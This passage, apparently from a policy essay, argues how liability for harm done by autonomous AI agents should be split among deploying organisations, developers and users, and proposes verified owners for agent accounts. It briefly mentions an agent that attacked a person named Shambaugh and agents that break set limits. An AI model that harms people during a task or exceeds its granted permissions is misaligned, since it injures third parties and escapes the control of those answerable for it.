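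On balance, the organisation that set up the trigger and granted the permissions should answer first to the people its agent harms, who shouldn't have to find out whether the fault was in the model, the harness or an old instruction. The organisation can then seek repayment from the developer if the logs show that the agent broke a properly set limit. For consumer assistants such as dots, the developer also runs the harness and the cloud computer, so it has most of the control an employer would have at work and should carry most of the responsibility. Users should still answer for their own choices, such as telling the assistant to buy concert tickets at any price.

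This arrangement works only if there is someone to receive the claim. Shambaugh did not know who owned the agent he faced, and its operator came forward only anonymously. GitHub's terms already make a person responsible for what an automated account does, but that does little for the target of an attack if nobody can reach that person. Platforms could require agent accounts to have an owner whose identity they have verified, and could forward complaints to that owner without publishing the name.
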